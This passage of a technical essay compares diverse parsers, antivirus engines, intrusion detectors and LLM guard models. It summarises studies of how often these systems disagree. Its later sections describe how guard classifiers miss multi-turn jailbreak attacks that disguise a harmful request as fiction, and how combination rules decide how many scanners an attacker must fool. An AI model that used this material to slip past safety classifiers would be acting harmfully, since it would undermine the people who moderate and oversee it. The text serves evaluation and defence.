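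Rewriting a message changes its bytes, so it can invalidate a signature that covers them, and it can also create ambiguities. Ali and Smith describe how OpenSSL treated leading zeros in certain identifiers as significant but left them out when it printed a certificate as text. A program that read the text would treat identifiers that differed only in those zeros as the same. In another case, two web servers in an F5 product converted the same address to different standard forms, which led to a serious vulnerability.

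Rejecting every ambiguous message avoids having to choose an interpretation, but it also blocks some legitimate messages. PyPI, the main repository for Python packages, took this approach after a popular installer was found to extract ZIP files differently from Python's standard library. It now rejects archives that contain duplicate file names, that have extra data at the end or whose two descriptions of their contents list different files. Every package on PyPI goes through this check, so it also protects people with old installers. According to Alpha-Omega (2025), a project that funds open-source security, the installers had not become stricter themselves because programs have to keep opening old archives, so they continue to support old features and bugs for a long time.

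The web has no single checkpoint that enforces the HTTP rules. *Studying Conformance to the HTTP Specifications and its Security Impact* tested nine web servers and 9,990 live hosts against 106 rules and found that most broke at least one rule. A proxy that enforced every rule would probably block many sites that work today.

Designers of new formats can require strictness from the start. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between AI agents, specifies one strict reading wherever implementations might differ and uses shared test cases to define the correct result. If a receiver can't determine whether a claim is valid, it treats the claim as unproven but still accepts the message, which penalizes the sender less than rejecting it would.

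Newer versions of HTTP have removed the basic form of request smuggling. But Topcuoglu and colleagues point out that disagreements about addresses and host names remain, and nearly all servers still accept HTTP/1.1. Proxies also often use HTTP/1.1 to contact the servers behind them, so they must translate requests, which can introduce new errors.

### The case against a single shared parser

Using the same parser in every component requires no new protocol, but every component has to use the same version and settings, as Python's change to numbers shows. Sharing a parser also doesn't help if a component alters a message after checking it. OpenBSD's proxy, relayd, could corrupt the length of a request after validating it. Kallus and colleagues smuggled requests from one copy of relayd to another, even though both contained the same parser.

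A more basic objection is that a shared parser makes every component fail on the same message. How much this matters depends on the failure. If the parser misreads a value, the checker and the next program both use the same wrong value. The photo shop might print the wrong number of copies, but never more than the checker approved, so an attacker gains little from this kind of error.

A shared misreading is more dangerous when a security check depends on the misread value. LibreSSL misread certain dates, so it could accept expired certificates. Passing the misread date to a second component would only have spread the mistake. A different parser could have caught it if the system refused any certificate whose date the two parsers read differently.

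Crashes are the strongest argument for diversity. Kallus and colleagues found that a negative body length could send Mongoose, a web server for small devices, into an endless loop. If a proxy and the server behind it both had this fault, one message could disable both. A flaw that let an attacker take over a shared parser would be worse, because the attacker could exploit it in both the checker and the program it protects.

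Using different parsers does not reliably protect against shared faults, though. *VUPER* (2026) describes a formally verified parser for a compact message format used in mobile networks. Its developers used it as an oracle to test existing parsers and found four classes of error that occurred in all of them, so running any two of those parsers together would not have protected against these errors.

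Engineers can use a single shared parser and still compare it with others before release, when a disagreement takes only time to investigate. They can also run a second parser in production, as long as the system rejects every message on which the two differ and passes only one parser's result to the program that acts on it. The second parser can then block a message but can't change how the system interprets it. Running it takes extra computing time and blocks some legitimate messages that are written in unusual ways.

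## Virus scanners and intrusion detectors run side by side

Some organizations run several antivirus scanners on the same files and block a file if any of them flags it. One such system, CloudAV, sends suspicious programs from users' computers to a central service that checks them with several products. This usually adds little delay. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that computers in a six-month university trial could answer more than 99% of checks from a local record of previous results.

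### Thirty-two engines on the same malware

For *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) collected 1,599 malware samples between February and August 2008 from honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract attacks. They submitted each sample daily for 30 days to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many companies' scanners. Because every sample had attacked a honeypot and ran on Windows, they counted a miss whenever one of the 32 engines raised no alarm.

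Most of the 32 engines missed less than 10% of their checks, where one check is one sample on one day. The best missed 0.027%, two others less than 0.1%, 13 between 0.1% and 1%, and ten between 1% and 10%. The remaining six missed between 23% and 98%. Only one of the 1,599 samples set off all 32 engines every time.

Under "block if any blocks", 91 of the 496 possible pairs missed nothing, including one pair of free products. Combining two weak engines helped little, and 14 of the 15 pairs formed from the six worst engines still missed more than 10%. About a third of all pairs (163) beat the best single engine, so picking two engines at random would probably have been worse than buying the best one, though buyers seldom know beforehand which engine that is.

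Bishop and colleagues extended the analysis to larger sets. They dropped the six worst engines, which no administrator would choose and which would have exaggerated the benefit of diversity.

| Engines in the set | Possible sets | Sets that missed nothing | Sets that missed at least 0.1% of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 0 | 23 |
| 2 | 325 | 80 (25%) | 131 (40%) |
| 3 | 2,600 | 1,353 (52%) | 324 (12%) |
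| 5 | 65,780 | 57,033 (87%) | 444 (0.7%) |
| 10 | 5,311,735 | 5,306,587 (99.9%) | 1 |
| 15 | 7,726,160 | 7,726,160 (100%) | 0 |

Ten of the 26 engines missed at least 1% on their own, but every pair missed less than 1%. On any given day, no sample got past more than 14 engines, so any 15 together caught every sample.

The same counts show that the engines did not fail independently, though Bishop and colleagues don't make the comparison. Each of the 26 engines missed less than 10% of its checks. If misses were independent, a pair could reach a joint rate of 0.1% only if both members missed more than 1%. Ten engines did, and they form 45 pairs, but 131 pairs reached that rate. No set of three should have reached it, because three independent engines that each miss less than 10% would all miss together on less than 0.1% of checks, yet 324 sets did. Some samples were evidently hard for many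 vendors, which Salako and Strigini would expect even if the companies worked in complete isolation.

The share of sets that missed anything fell faster with each added engine. Bishop and colleagues fitted it with the formula p^(N²/2), where N is the number of engines. With p at about 0.87, the formula gives 0.095% for ten engines, close to the observed 0.097%. They couldn't explain the close fit but hoped the formula might predict the performance of large sets from tests of pairs. Part of the accelerating decline, however, comes from drawing sets from a fixed pool. A sample that gets past 14 of 26 engines defeats 28% of the possible pairs but only 0.02% of the possible sets of ten. If each added engine cut the share by the same factor as the first two, 0.17% would remain. The formula may therefore reflect the pool of 26 as much as antivirus engines in general.

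The data also contain less independent evidence than you would expect from 1,599 samples and 30 days. Much of the malware rewrote itself each time it spread, and 1,054 of the samples belonged to 81 families. VirusTotal passed poorly detected samples on to the vendors, so the test helped the engines improve and probably made them more alike. The researchers also tested only the component that matches files against signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware, while complete products also monitor how programs behave.

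### Signatures that arrive late or disappear

A user is exposed to new malware until their vendor writes a signature for it. If several engines run together, the exposure ends when the fastest vendor does so. Bishop and colleagues call the period of exposure the "at risk time". Even among the 160 hardest samples, the engines differed in which ones they missed and for how long, so adding an engine often shortened exposure that it didn't prevent.

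Updates could also make detection worse. One engine detected 586 of the samples at first but missed them on a later day, and another did this with 374. Five of the ten engines with the lowest overall miss rates also lost detections this way. Gashi and colleagues suggest that vendors may have deleted signatures that were causing false alarms. If so, the deletions reduced false blocks but also caused these misses.

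In one case, two engines each repeatedly stopped and resumed detecting the same sample over the month. There was only one day when both missed it, so a user running both would have been exposed for just that day.

Neither study measured false alarms, because neither included harmless files. Bishop and colleagues considered adding some but thought critics could call any selection unrepresentative. Their tables therefore show the benefit of "block if any blocks" but not how many harmless files it would block.

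### Two intrusion detectors with different rules

An intrusion detector examines network traffic and raises an alert or blocks the connection when something matches its rules. Snort and Suricata are widely used open-source detectors and work in much the same way. Each has a blacklist of suspect internet addresses and a set of rules, many of which search the traffic for particular text.

Asad and Gashi (2022), in *Dynamical analysis of diversity in rule-based open source network intrusion detection systems*, collected the default rules and blacklists of two such systems from May to October 2017. The blacklists together contained 177,504 addresses, of which only 3,991 (2.2%) ever appeared on both. The rules overlapped even less: of about 23,000 that search for text, only a hundred or so had the same search text in both systems. This probably understates the overlap, since two rules can catch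 the same attack by looking for different parts of it.

Rule sets that do overlap provide hardly any diversity. Snort has a paid rule set and a free one for registered users. Each contains roughly 12,000 rules, nearly all of them the same, but the free set receives new rules about 30 days later. Running one copy of Snort with each set would add practically nothing to running the paid set alone.

Asad and Gashi then ran 14 days of real traffic from City, University of London, through both detectors. Snort alone raised alerts on 12.4 million connections, Suricata alone on 11.9 million, and both on only 784 connections.

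On August 1, Snort flagged about 1.01 million connections and Suricata about 0.78 million, but both flagged only 53 of the same connections, fewer than chance would produce. If the alerts were independent, an overlap that small would require the network to have carried about 15 billion connections that day, or 170,000 every second, which is implausible for one university. The two systems detected different things, so a disagreement between them is poor evidence that either is faulty, unlike a disagreement between two engines that enforce the same Cedar policy.

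Asad and Gashi therefore suggest that an organization that can run only one detector should load both rule sets into it, after tuning them to limit false alarms. This would preserve most of the diversity, which comes from the rules, but it would not protect against a bug in the detector itself.

Rule updates changed the alerts abruptly here too. Suricata's August 24 rules raised 76,469 fewer alerts on the previous day's traffic than its August 23 rules. Asad and Gashi suggest that alerts that disappear under newer rules may have been false alarms, and that connections flagged only by newer rules may have been attacks the older rules missed. Suricata also sometimes failed to raise an alert even though the rule was present and had fired on the same traffic in another run, so some of the measured disagreement can come from one program's inconsistency between runs.

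### "Any", "majority" and "all" on real counts

The results depend heavily on how alerts are combined. The figures for August 1, for example, appear to include every connection flagged by at least one of seven dated versions of a detector's rules.

| Rule | Connections flagged |
|---|---|
| Snort alone | 1,012,948 |
| Suricata alone | 777,257 |
| Any (at least one detector) | 1,790,152 |
| Majority (more than half of two) | 53 |
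| All must agree | 53 |

With two detectors, a majority means both, so the "majority" and "all" rules are the same. The "any" rule produces about 21 alerts per second, far more than a team could investigate, while the "all" rule produces about two an hour.

Nobody labelled the traffic, so the numbers of misses and false alarms are unknown, but the counts put bounds on both. Suppose one in 1,000 flagged connections, or 1,790 in total, was a real attack. "Any" would catch all 1,790 and raise 1,788,362 false alarms. "All" would raise at most 53 false alarms, but it would also catch at most 53 attacks and miss at least 97%. Neither setting is a sensible way to run these two detectors with their default rules.

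What counts as a false alarm depends on the organization. The university's IT staff told Asad and Gashi that they wanted alerts about real attacks on programs the university doesn't run, even though those attacks can do no harm there. Their reasons were that users might ask for those programs later and that such an attack might precede one on something the university did run.

Operators also have little published guidance for choosing between the tools. *Multi-Dimensional Quality Evaluation of Open-Source IDS/IPS Tools* (Thakurathi and Ansari, June 2026) described the lack of an independent framework for comparing Snort, Suricata and a third detector, Zeek, as a significant problem.

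Requiring a majority differs from requiring all detectors to agree only when there are three or more, and VirusTotal has dozens. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tracked 14,423 Windows programs from the day they were first submitted to VirusTotal in August 2018. They had 65 engines rescan each file daily for more than a year. They chose the files so that about half had been flagged by at least one engine on the first day. This table shows how the combined verdict behaved when a given number of engines had to flag a file for it to count as malicious.

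| Engines that must object, out of 65 | Files always malicious | Files always harmless | Files whose verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ("any") | 7,067 | 1,352 | 6,004 |
| 2 | 7,006 | 6,975 | 442 |
| 40 | 2,376 | 7,690 | 4,357 |

Requiring two engines rather than one to flag a file barely reduced the number of files always labelled malicious, but it cut the number whose label changed by 93%. Many of the single-engine detections were brief. When Zhu and colleagues removed verdicts that an engine reversed almost at once, the number of files always labelled harmless under the "any" rule, where one detection is enough, rose from 1,352 to 5,289. With a threshold of 33 engines, a bare majority, between 10% and 30% of the files changed label. Of 93 research papers whose labelling method Zhu and colleagues could identify, 50 had used the "any" rule.

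A stable verdict can still be wrong, and nobody knew whether these files were malicious. Counting the engines that agree also overstates the evidence if some of them effectively duplicate each other's verdicts.

### Scanners whose verdicts move together

To find such engines, Zhu and colleagues compared how each pair judged the same files over time:

1. They wrote an engine's daily verdicts on a file as a row of zeros (harmless) and ones (malicious).
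2. They cut each row into weeks. For each week, they counted the changes in each direction and the longest runs of zeros and of ones.
3. They scored how similar two engines' counts were for each file, with 1 for a perfect match, and averaged the scores over all files.
4. They grouped engines whose average was within about 0.01 of a perfect match.

This produced five groups containing 16 of the 65 engines. The largest consisted of BitDefender, GData, ESET-NOD32, Ad-Aware, Emsisoft and MicroWorld-eScan. A typical pair of engines from this group scored above 0.99 on 98% of the files. The second group contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee products, and the other three had two engines each.

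The scores need the same caution as raw agreement, because most engines label most harmless files harmless. For 6,975 of the files, no two engines ever flagged the file on the same day, so even unrelated engines would have had almost identical rows. The measure is also lenient about timing. In Zhu and colleagues' example, two engines each flag a file for a single day, eight days apart, and still score 0.87. But the five groups are unlikely to be an artifact, because the other 49 engines were scored on the same files with the same measure and formed no groups.

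Zhu and colleagues could explain some of the matches. ZoneAlarm uses Kaspersky's engine, AVG and Avast merged into one company in 2016, and K7AntiVirus and K7GW come from a single company, as do the two McAfee products. Zhu and colleagues gave no reason why Microsoft and Cyren matched McAfee, or why the six engines in the largest group matched one another. A shared licensed engine would produce such matches, but they didn't establish that there was one in either case.

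They also looked for engines that follow others. If one engine changed its verdict on a file and another made the same change within seven days, they counted the second as influenced by the first. AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit seemed to follow nearly every other engine, while no engine led all the others.

This is weak evidence of copying. The score divides the number of matching changes by the total number of changes made by the engine that changed first, so an engine that constantly changes its verdicts will seem to follow every other engine. AegisLab and F-Secure made more changes than any other engines, and AegisLab alone accounted for 14% of all changes. Two vendors may also react separately to the same news, or to a sample that VirusTotal has sent to both. The study therefore supports shared engines and common ownership as causes of correlated verdicts, but does not prove that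 vendors copy each other's labels.

Whatever the cause, an operator who counts votes should count such a group as one vote. If blocking requires objections from five engines, a single mistake shared by the six engines in the largest group is enough to block a harmless file. If one objection is enough to block a file, those six engines together catch hardly more malware than one of them would alone.

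### False alarms that coincide

To measure accuracy, Zhu and colleagues made files they knew to be malicious or harmless. They used two obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code without changing what it does, to turn four pieces of ransomware into 120 new files. They made 80 more the same way from two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting program, and built another 156 harmless programs without scrambling them.

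The engines raised almost no false alarms on the ordinary harmless programs. On the scrambled harmless programs, about three-quarters of the engines raised at least one false alarm, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of the files. Many engines, including Microsoft's and Symantec's, apparently treated scrambling itself as a sign of malware, although legitimate companies also scramble code to protect it from copying.

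Voting can't remove an error that so many engines make. With the scrambled harmless files in the test, getting at least 95% of flagged files to be malicious meant requiring about 45 to 55 of the 65 engines to flag a file, and that rule caught only about half of the malware. With ordinary harmless programs instead, requiring anywhere from 2 to 15 engines worked well. Using only trusted engines didn't solve the problem. Requiring all nine engines that earlier researchers had considered reputable to agree missed about half of the malware.

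The scrambled files all come from only six original programs, so the exact thresholds won't carry over to other files. They also may not apply to the products people install. Zhu and colleagues compared 36 engines on VirusTotal with the same vendors' desktop versions and found that the verdicts differed on more than a quarter of the malware. The desktop versions generally raised fewer false alarms but missed more malware.

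### When someone is looking for the gap

The honeypot samples were malware that happened to be spreading in 2008, and nothing suggests that their makers had designed them to get past a particular set of scanners. Security engineers often object that failure rates mean little against an opponent who deliberately chooses each input. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) reply in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that this confuses the cause of a failure with its timing. The attacker acts deliberately but doesn't know the system completely, and the defender doesn't know what the attacker will try or when it will work. New kinds of successful attack are therefore still unpredictable to the defender, and one can reasonably estimate the time until the first.

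After that first success, an attacker may use the hole again and again until somebody closes it, whereas an unusual input that makes a program fail by accident remains as rare as before. If a pair of scanners misses one file in 10,000, the owner might expect one miss per 10,000 files, but an attacker who has found such a file can send it to every customer that day. The miss rate measured before the discovery doesn't predict the losses after it, so Littlewood and Strigini would treat the two periods separately.

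They also accept that some probabilities are harder to estimate than others. Vandalism by large crowds leaves plenty of data for predicting more of it, but past records are almost no help in predicting a single attack by a hostile government. Even then, they argue, probability can show which of two designs is better over a wide range of assumptions, and using it forces experts to state their reasoning so that others can question it.

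Besides separating the teams or making them use different methods, designers can use what they know about each layer's weaknesses to choose a next layer that is strongest against the attacks most likely to get through the others. Littlewood and Strigini call this "tailored diversity".

The antivirus and intrusion-detection studies mostly measured unplanned diversity. Tailoring that diversity would require labels showing which connections were attacks, which Asad and Gashi lacked. They counted about 777,000 connections on August 1 that Suricata flagged and Snort let pass, but could not tell whether any were attacks.

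The combination rule also determines how many scanners an attacker has to fool. To get malware past three scanners, the attacker must fool all three under "any", two under a majority vote, and only one if all must agree before a file is blocked. The order reverses for an attacker who wants to disrupt a business by getting its harmless files blocked. Under "any", that attacker has to trigger only the most easily fooled scanner.

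## How often guard models disagree about the same text

Guard models differ in what their developers built them to find, as Snort and Suricata do, but guard models' verdicts overlap much more than those of Snort and Suricata. The amount of overlap depends on the developers' lists of harms and on the texts being judged.

### What a guard model receives and returns

The input to a guard model is a text, which may be a user's prompt, a chatbot's response or both. The model also needs a list of harms to look for. Some developers fix this list during training, while others let the operator supply it with each text. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe a small model that reads the list along with the text. It judges a prompt as follows:

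1. The operator chooses the checks to run, such as whether the prompt is safe and which kinds of harm it involves, and lists the possible labels for each.
2. The model reads the labels and the prompt together and gives each label a score between 0 and 1.
3. For the safety check, it returns "safe" or "unsafe", whichever scores higher. For the kinds of harm, it returns every label that scores at least 0.5.
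4. A fixed rule combines the answers. If the model has named any kind of harm, the prompt counts as unsafe, even if the safety check returned "safe".

Developers make different choices about the list, the cut-off and the final rule, and changing any of them can change the verdict on the same prompt. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) had to convert the outputs of three guards to a common form before comparing them in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe". Google's ShieldGemma returns a separate probability for each of four policies, so they counted a text as unsafe if any probability exceeded 0.5. WildGuard returns separate labels for whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal, and they used only the harm label.

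ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Llama Guard 3 has fourteen categories, including intellectual property. Because each developer's list acts as a separate specification, Llama Guard 3 should probably flag a request for the full lyrics of a new pop song, and ShieldGemma should not.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on texts written to break rules from more than 150 published policies, and on harmless texts about the same topics. On cybersecurity rules, WildGuard caught 86.2% of the violations and Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9%. On rules drawn from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, WildGuard caught 90.2% and Llama Guard 4 only 3.4%. But WildGuard's F1 score of 66.4 on the GDPR rules implies that nearly half the texts it flagged were harmless, so it was not necessarily better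 at applying them.

### Three guards on 300,000 web sentences

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared the verdicts of three guard models on about 308,000 sentences from public web pages. The models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model whose harm list has 66 categories. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.604 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.340 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.301 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard.

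The researchers also ran four simpler filters, of the kind developers use to clean training data. Among the 257,210 sentences that none of these filters flagged, the guards flagged text for very different reasons.

| Guard | Most common categories, as a share of its "unsafe" verdicts |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property 34.7%, privacy 33.9%, indiscriminate weapons 6.7% |
| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity 75.1%, socioeconomic harms 11.8%, information and safety 9.9% |
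| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts 24.0%, politically sensitive topics 22.8%, sexual content 19.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard differs from the other two because its list of categories derives from Meta's usage policy and gives heavy weight to intellectual property and privacy. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Each guard flagged only 1.5% to 4.2% of the sentences behind these percentages, and there is no such breakdown for the sentences that the filters flagged, which the guards flagged far more often. Two guards can also assign a sentence to different categories and still both block it.

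The guards also differ in strictness. Among sentences that mention women and that at least one filter flagged, Llama Guard flagged 30.1%, MD-Judge 43.3% and Qwen3Guard 56.5%. These gaps limit how high kappa can go. On these sentences, kappa between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard could not exceed 0.50 even if Qwen3Guard flagged everything Llama Guard flagged. The limit for Llama Guard and MD-Judge is 0.72. The actual values across all sentences are well below these limits, so differences in strictness probably explain only part of the disagreement. Stranisci and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, which made it stricter than it would have been in loose mode.

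Two guards can agree closely without following the same policy. One of the simple filters checks text against a list of sexual words, regardless of context. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard each agreed with that filter (kappa of about 0.50) more than with Llama Guard, so part of their agreement with each other may come from reacting to the same words. The guards also flagged between 66% and 99% of the filter-flagged sentences mentioning Central America. Stranisci and colleagues treat this as bias against the region, but 99.3% of those sentences contained a word from the list, so the guards may have been reacting to sexual content.

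Two linguistics students on an internship judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those the guards flagged. This figure is not a false-block rate, because the researchers asked the students whether to remove the text from a collection, not whether a chatbot should respond to it, and deliberately included many sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed. The students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but since both wanted to keep most of them, kappa was only 0.46.

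Guard models are meant to judge prompts and responses, whereas the study used single sentences from web pages, chosen because they mentioned gender or regional origin. The kappas show that the three guards apply different standards, but not how often they would disagree about ordinary chatbot traffic.

### The same judges on different texts

How often two judges disagree depends heavily on which texts they are given. *MUSE* compares WildGuard with GPT-5.2, which sorts each response into one of five levels, from direct refusal to full compliance. Their raw agreement was near-perfect on responses to direct harmful requests, almost all of which the tested chatbots refused. *MUSE* also compares the two on 290 responses from longer attacks, in which an attacking model works toward the request over several attempts, for example by presenting it as fiction.

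*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) also compares Llama Guard 3 with a Qwen model acting as a judge, using 5,040 responses from six chatbot models. The table includes the chatbot models whose responses they agreed about most and least.

| Judges | Responses judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard and GPT-5.2 | To direct requests; only full compliance counts as unsafe | 98.3% | 0.65 |
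| WildGuard and GPT-5.2 | From longer attacks; only full compliance counts as unsafe | 62.1% | 0.28 |
| WildGuard and GPT-5.2 | From longer attacks; partial compliance counts too | 77.9% | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 3 and a Qwen judge | From OLMo 3 Instruct | not given | 0.42 |
| Llama Guard 3 and a Qwen judge | From Llama 3.1 70B | not given | −0.24 |

Much of the disagreement on the longer attacks was about whether partial compliance counts as harmful. WildGuard called 59% of those responses harmful. GPT-5.2 judged that 35% complied fully and 69% complied at least partly, so WildGuard's standard lies between the two. Counting partial compliance as unsafe reduces the number of disagreements from 110 to 64. On direct requests, the same change slightly lowers agreement, to 97.3%, so neither cut-off is better for both sets. Two human reviewers who labelled 50 responses also disagreed about compliance,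 with a kappa of 0.56 on whether a response complied fully and 0.69 on whether it complied at least partly.

The developers stratified the sample instead of drawing it at random, so the 62.1% is not an estimate for real conversations. They also gave WildGuard the plain harmful goal instead of the attacker's disguised wording. A guard in use would receive only the disguised wording and might do worse.

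The negative kappa for Llama 3.1 70B means that the two judges agreed less often than chance would predict. Each judge flagged text that the other allowed. The Qwen judge flagged general explanations, such as how lock picking works, which Llama Guard allowed because they gave no instructions for an attack. Each verdict is defensible under some policy. But Llama Guard also flagged refusals that few operators would want to block, such as "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable", apparently because they named a dangerous topic.

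Llama Guard 3 doesn't always behave this way. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, it agreed with WildGuard on 93% of 200 responses. Of the 14 they disagreed on, seven were treated as compliance only by Llama Guard and seven only by WildGuard, which suggests the two were about equally strict in this comparison.

### Hate speech without a shared definition

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, built about 1.3 million sentences from templates, each combining one of 125 groups of people with a hateful, neutral or positive phrase. They gave the sentences to seven systems, including moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API and general-purpose models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They supplied no definition of hate speech, to see what each system would treat as hateful by default.

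Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. These scores can't be compared directly, because each system has its own scale and cut-off. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's service flags a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence it scored at 0.5. For the general-purpose models, the cut-off varied with the group the sentence mentioned.

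Changing the cut-offs would not remove some of the differences. For positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99, while OpenAI's averaged 0.03. An operator could reasonably block praise for the Klan or decide that only attacks on people count as hate speech. The scores don't show whether Mistral chose the broader policy or its model just reacts to the group's name.

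These systems are now about two years old, so the exact scores are dated, and template sentences lack the slang and context of real posts. But the study shows that when nobody supplies a definition, the choice of system largely determines the policy.

### Several models with one written policy

If different lists cause much of the disagreement, giving every model the same list should reduce it. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The policy has 177 rules in about 3,000 words, compared with more than 26,000 words for Meta's. The models classified 4,000 posts, each as one of ten kinds of violation or "no moderation".

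Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the two best open models, agreed well. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, their agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure that is less sensitive than kappa when most items get the same label. Their agreement was higher on the other posts. We can't conclude that sharing a policy made them agree better than the three guards did on web sentences, because the models, texts and measure were all different.

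Majumdar and colleagues got their better evidence by giving the same models different amounts of the policy. With only a short definition of each label, the models flagged far more random posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules for specific cases roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and increased agreement between most pairs of models. Adding the general principles behind the policy had little effect on agreement and sometimes lowered it slightly.

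Some of the remaining disagreements wouldn't affect whether a post is blocked, as when one model labels a picture "sexual" and the other "porn". But Gemma 4 also often labelled a post "rude" when Qwen3.5 labelled it safe, and that difference would affect blocking. Both models had the same policy, but when the researchers asked for reasons, Gemma 4 tended to quote the policy's definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 quoted an exception for crude language that isn't an attack on anyone.

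Two of the researchers then reviewed the disagreements and chose the better decision in each case. Their choices agreed only weakly (kappa 0.27). Where one model had labelled a post "rude" and the other "safe", they accepted the same decision in 40% of cases. For many of these posts, the policy doesn't determine a right answer.

A guard trained on a fixed list may also fail to adopt a new one fully. Majumdar and colleagues ran Llama Guard 4 on 1,000 posts from news media, universities and similar organizations. The reviewers considered none of the posts unsafe. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of them using its own list and 4.5% using Bluesky's policy, so the switch cut false blocks by about 70%. Llama 4, the general-purpose model it is based on, flagged only 2.0% using Bluesky's policy.

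Shieldstral, which Mistral designed to work with any policy, flagged 34% of 1,000 random posts, although the reviewers judged only 2.7% unsafe. Majumdar and colleagues asked it ten questions about each post, one for each kind of violation, and flagged the post if any score reached the default cut-off of 0.5, so every harmless post had ten chances to be wrongly flagged. A higher cut-off might have helped, but they didn't test one.

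### Labels that are wrong

Researchers usually decide which of two guards is right by consulting a reference label, but that label is also someone's judgment. Of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, Majumdar and colleagues' reviewers judged only 83.7% unsafe. They also reviewed 1,000 unlabelled posts, chosen because they resembled labelled ones, and judged 34.6% unsafe. A guard that matched Bluesky's labels perfectly would be wrong about 509 of these 2,000 posts by the reviewers' standard.

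A written policy makes labels more consistent. The reviewers in Majumdar and colleagues' study labelled 100 posts as a trial, discussed their disagreements and wrote rules for borderline cases. They then reached a kappa of 0.813 on the full set. In *CourtGuard* (2026), three people applied one written safety policy to nine sets of responses. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two people, averaged 0.786 and ranged from 0.475 to 1 across the sets. The linguistics students, who had no such policy, reached 0.46. The texts also differed, so the written policy may not account for the whole gap.

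Wrong labels can also make two guards seem to fail together. If 20 of 1,000 texts labelled "harmful" are actually harmless, two good guards will both allow those 20, and a test will record 20 shared misses.

### Sorting a disagreement

When two Cedar engines disagree, a developer can look up the rule and find the bug. When two guard models disagree, an operator first has to find out what kind of disagreement it is. The studies above suggest the following order, which starts with the cheapest checks:

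1. Check that both models returned a usable verdict. Suppose one model, asked to label a joke about cats, replies with another joke. That is unreadable output, and the operator should record it separately instead of counting it as "safe" or "unsafe".
2. Adjust the cut-offs so that both models flag the same share of a large sample, then compare the verdicts again. If both models score a complaint about slow buses at 0.5, and one blocks at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, they differ only in threshold.
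3. Give both models the same written policy, or compare their harm lists by hand if they can't accept one. The request for song lyrics belongs here, because one list covers copyright and the other doesn't. This is a difference in policy.
4. Ask at least two people to judge the text under the operator's policy, without showing them the label or the models' verdicts. Consider the post "This junction is a damn joke, and so is whoever designed it", under a policy that forbids insults to people but allows swearing about things. If the reviewers can't agree, the case is ambiguous, and the policy's owner should write a rule for it.
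5. If the reviewers agree with each other, compare their answer with the reference label. Someone may have labelled "How do I kill the mold in my shower?" as violent because of one word. The reference label is wrong and needs correcting.
6. If the reviewers and the label agree, the model that differs has made an error. A guard that blocks "Sorry, I can't help you pick your neighbor's lock" has mistaken a refusal for help.

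The operator has to choose the cut-offs in step 2 for the whole sample, because moving a cut-off can make almost any single disagreement disappear. Step 2 may also need more than one setting. In Stranisci and colleagues' study, Qwen3Guard labelled a sentence about how doctors examine warts "controversial", while the other two guards labelled it safe. This was a disagreement only because the study counted "controversial" as unsafe. Qwen3Guard's loose mode counts it as safe, which would remove the disagreement.

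Unreadable output is rare in some systems, but some kinds of text produce it more often than others. Gemini 3.5 refused to judge up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, compared with 0.1% or 0.2% in some other tests. Fasching and Lelkes found that Mistral Large frequently refused to score sentences containing slurs. Leaving such cases out of a comparison therefore removes some of the texts an operator most needs to understand. Counting every text a judge refuses to score as "unsafe" can also be wrong. In *MUSE*, a content filter stopped the judge from evaluating 30 sampled responses, and human readers found that all 30 were refusals or unusable answers.

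Few operators can have people read every disagreement. As with the TLS results, they can group the texts by pattern of verdicts and review a random sample from each group. The sample should also include texts on which all the guards agree. All three guards in Stranisci and colleagues' study flagged a partisan sentence about immigration and voter registration that the researchers list among those worth keeping. A review limited to disagreements would have missed it.

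## What stacking guard models gains and costs

An operator who can't settle every disagreement between two guard models can run both and block whatever either one flags. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, measured the effect with a test set called AuthorizationPairs. Most of its cases are access requests from public examples for the policy engines Cedar and OpenFGA, and the engines supply the correct answers. Anyone with such rules would normally just run the engine, but the cases are useful for testing guards because nobody has to judge whether a guard was right.

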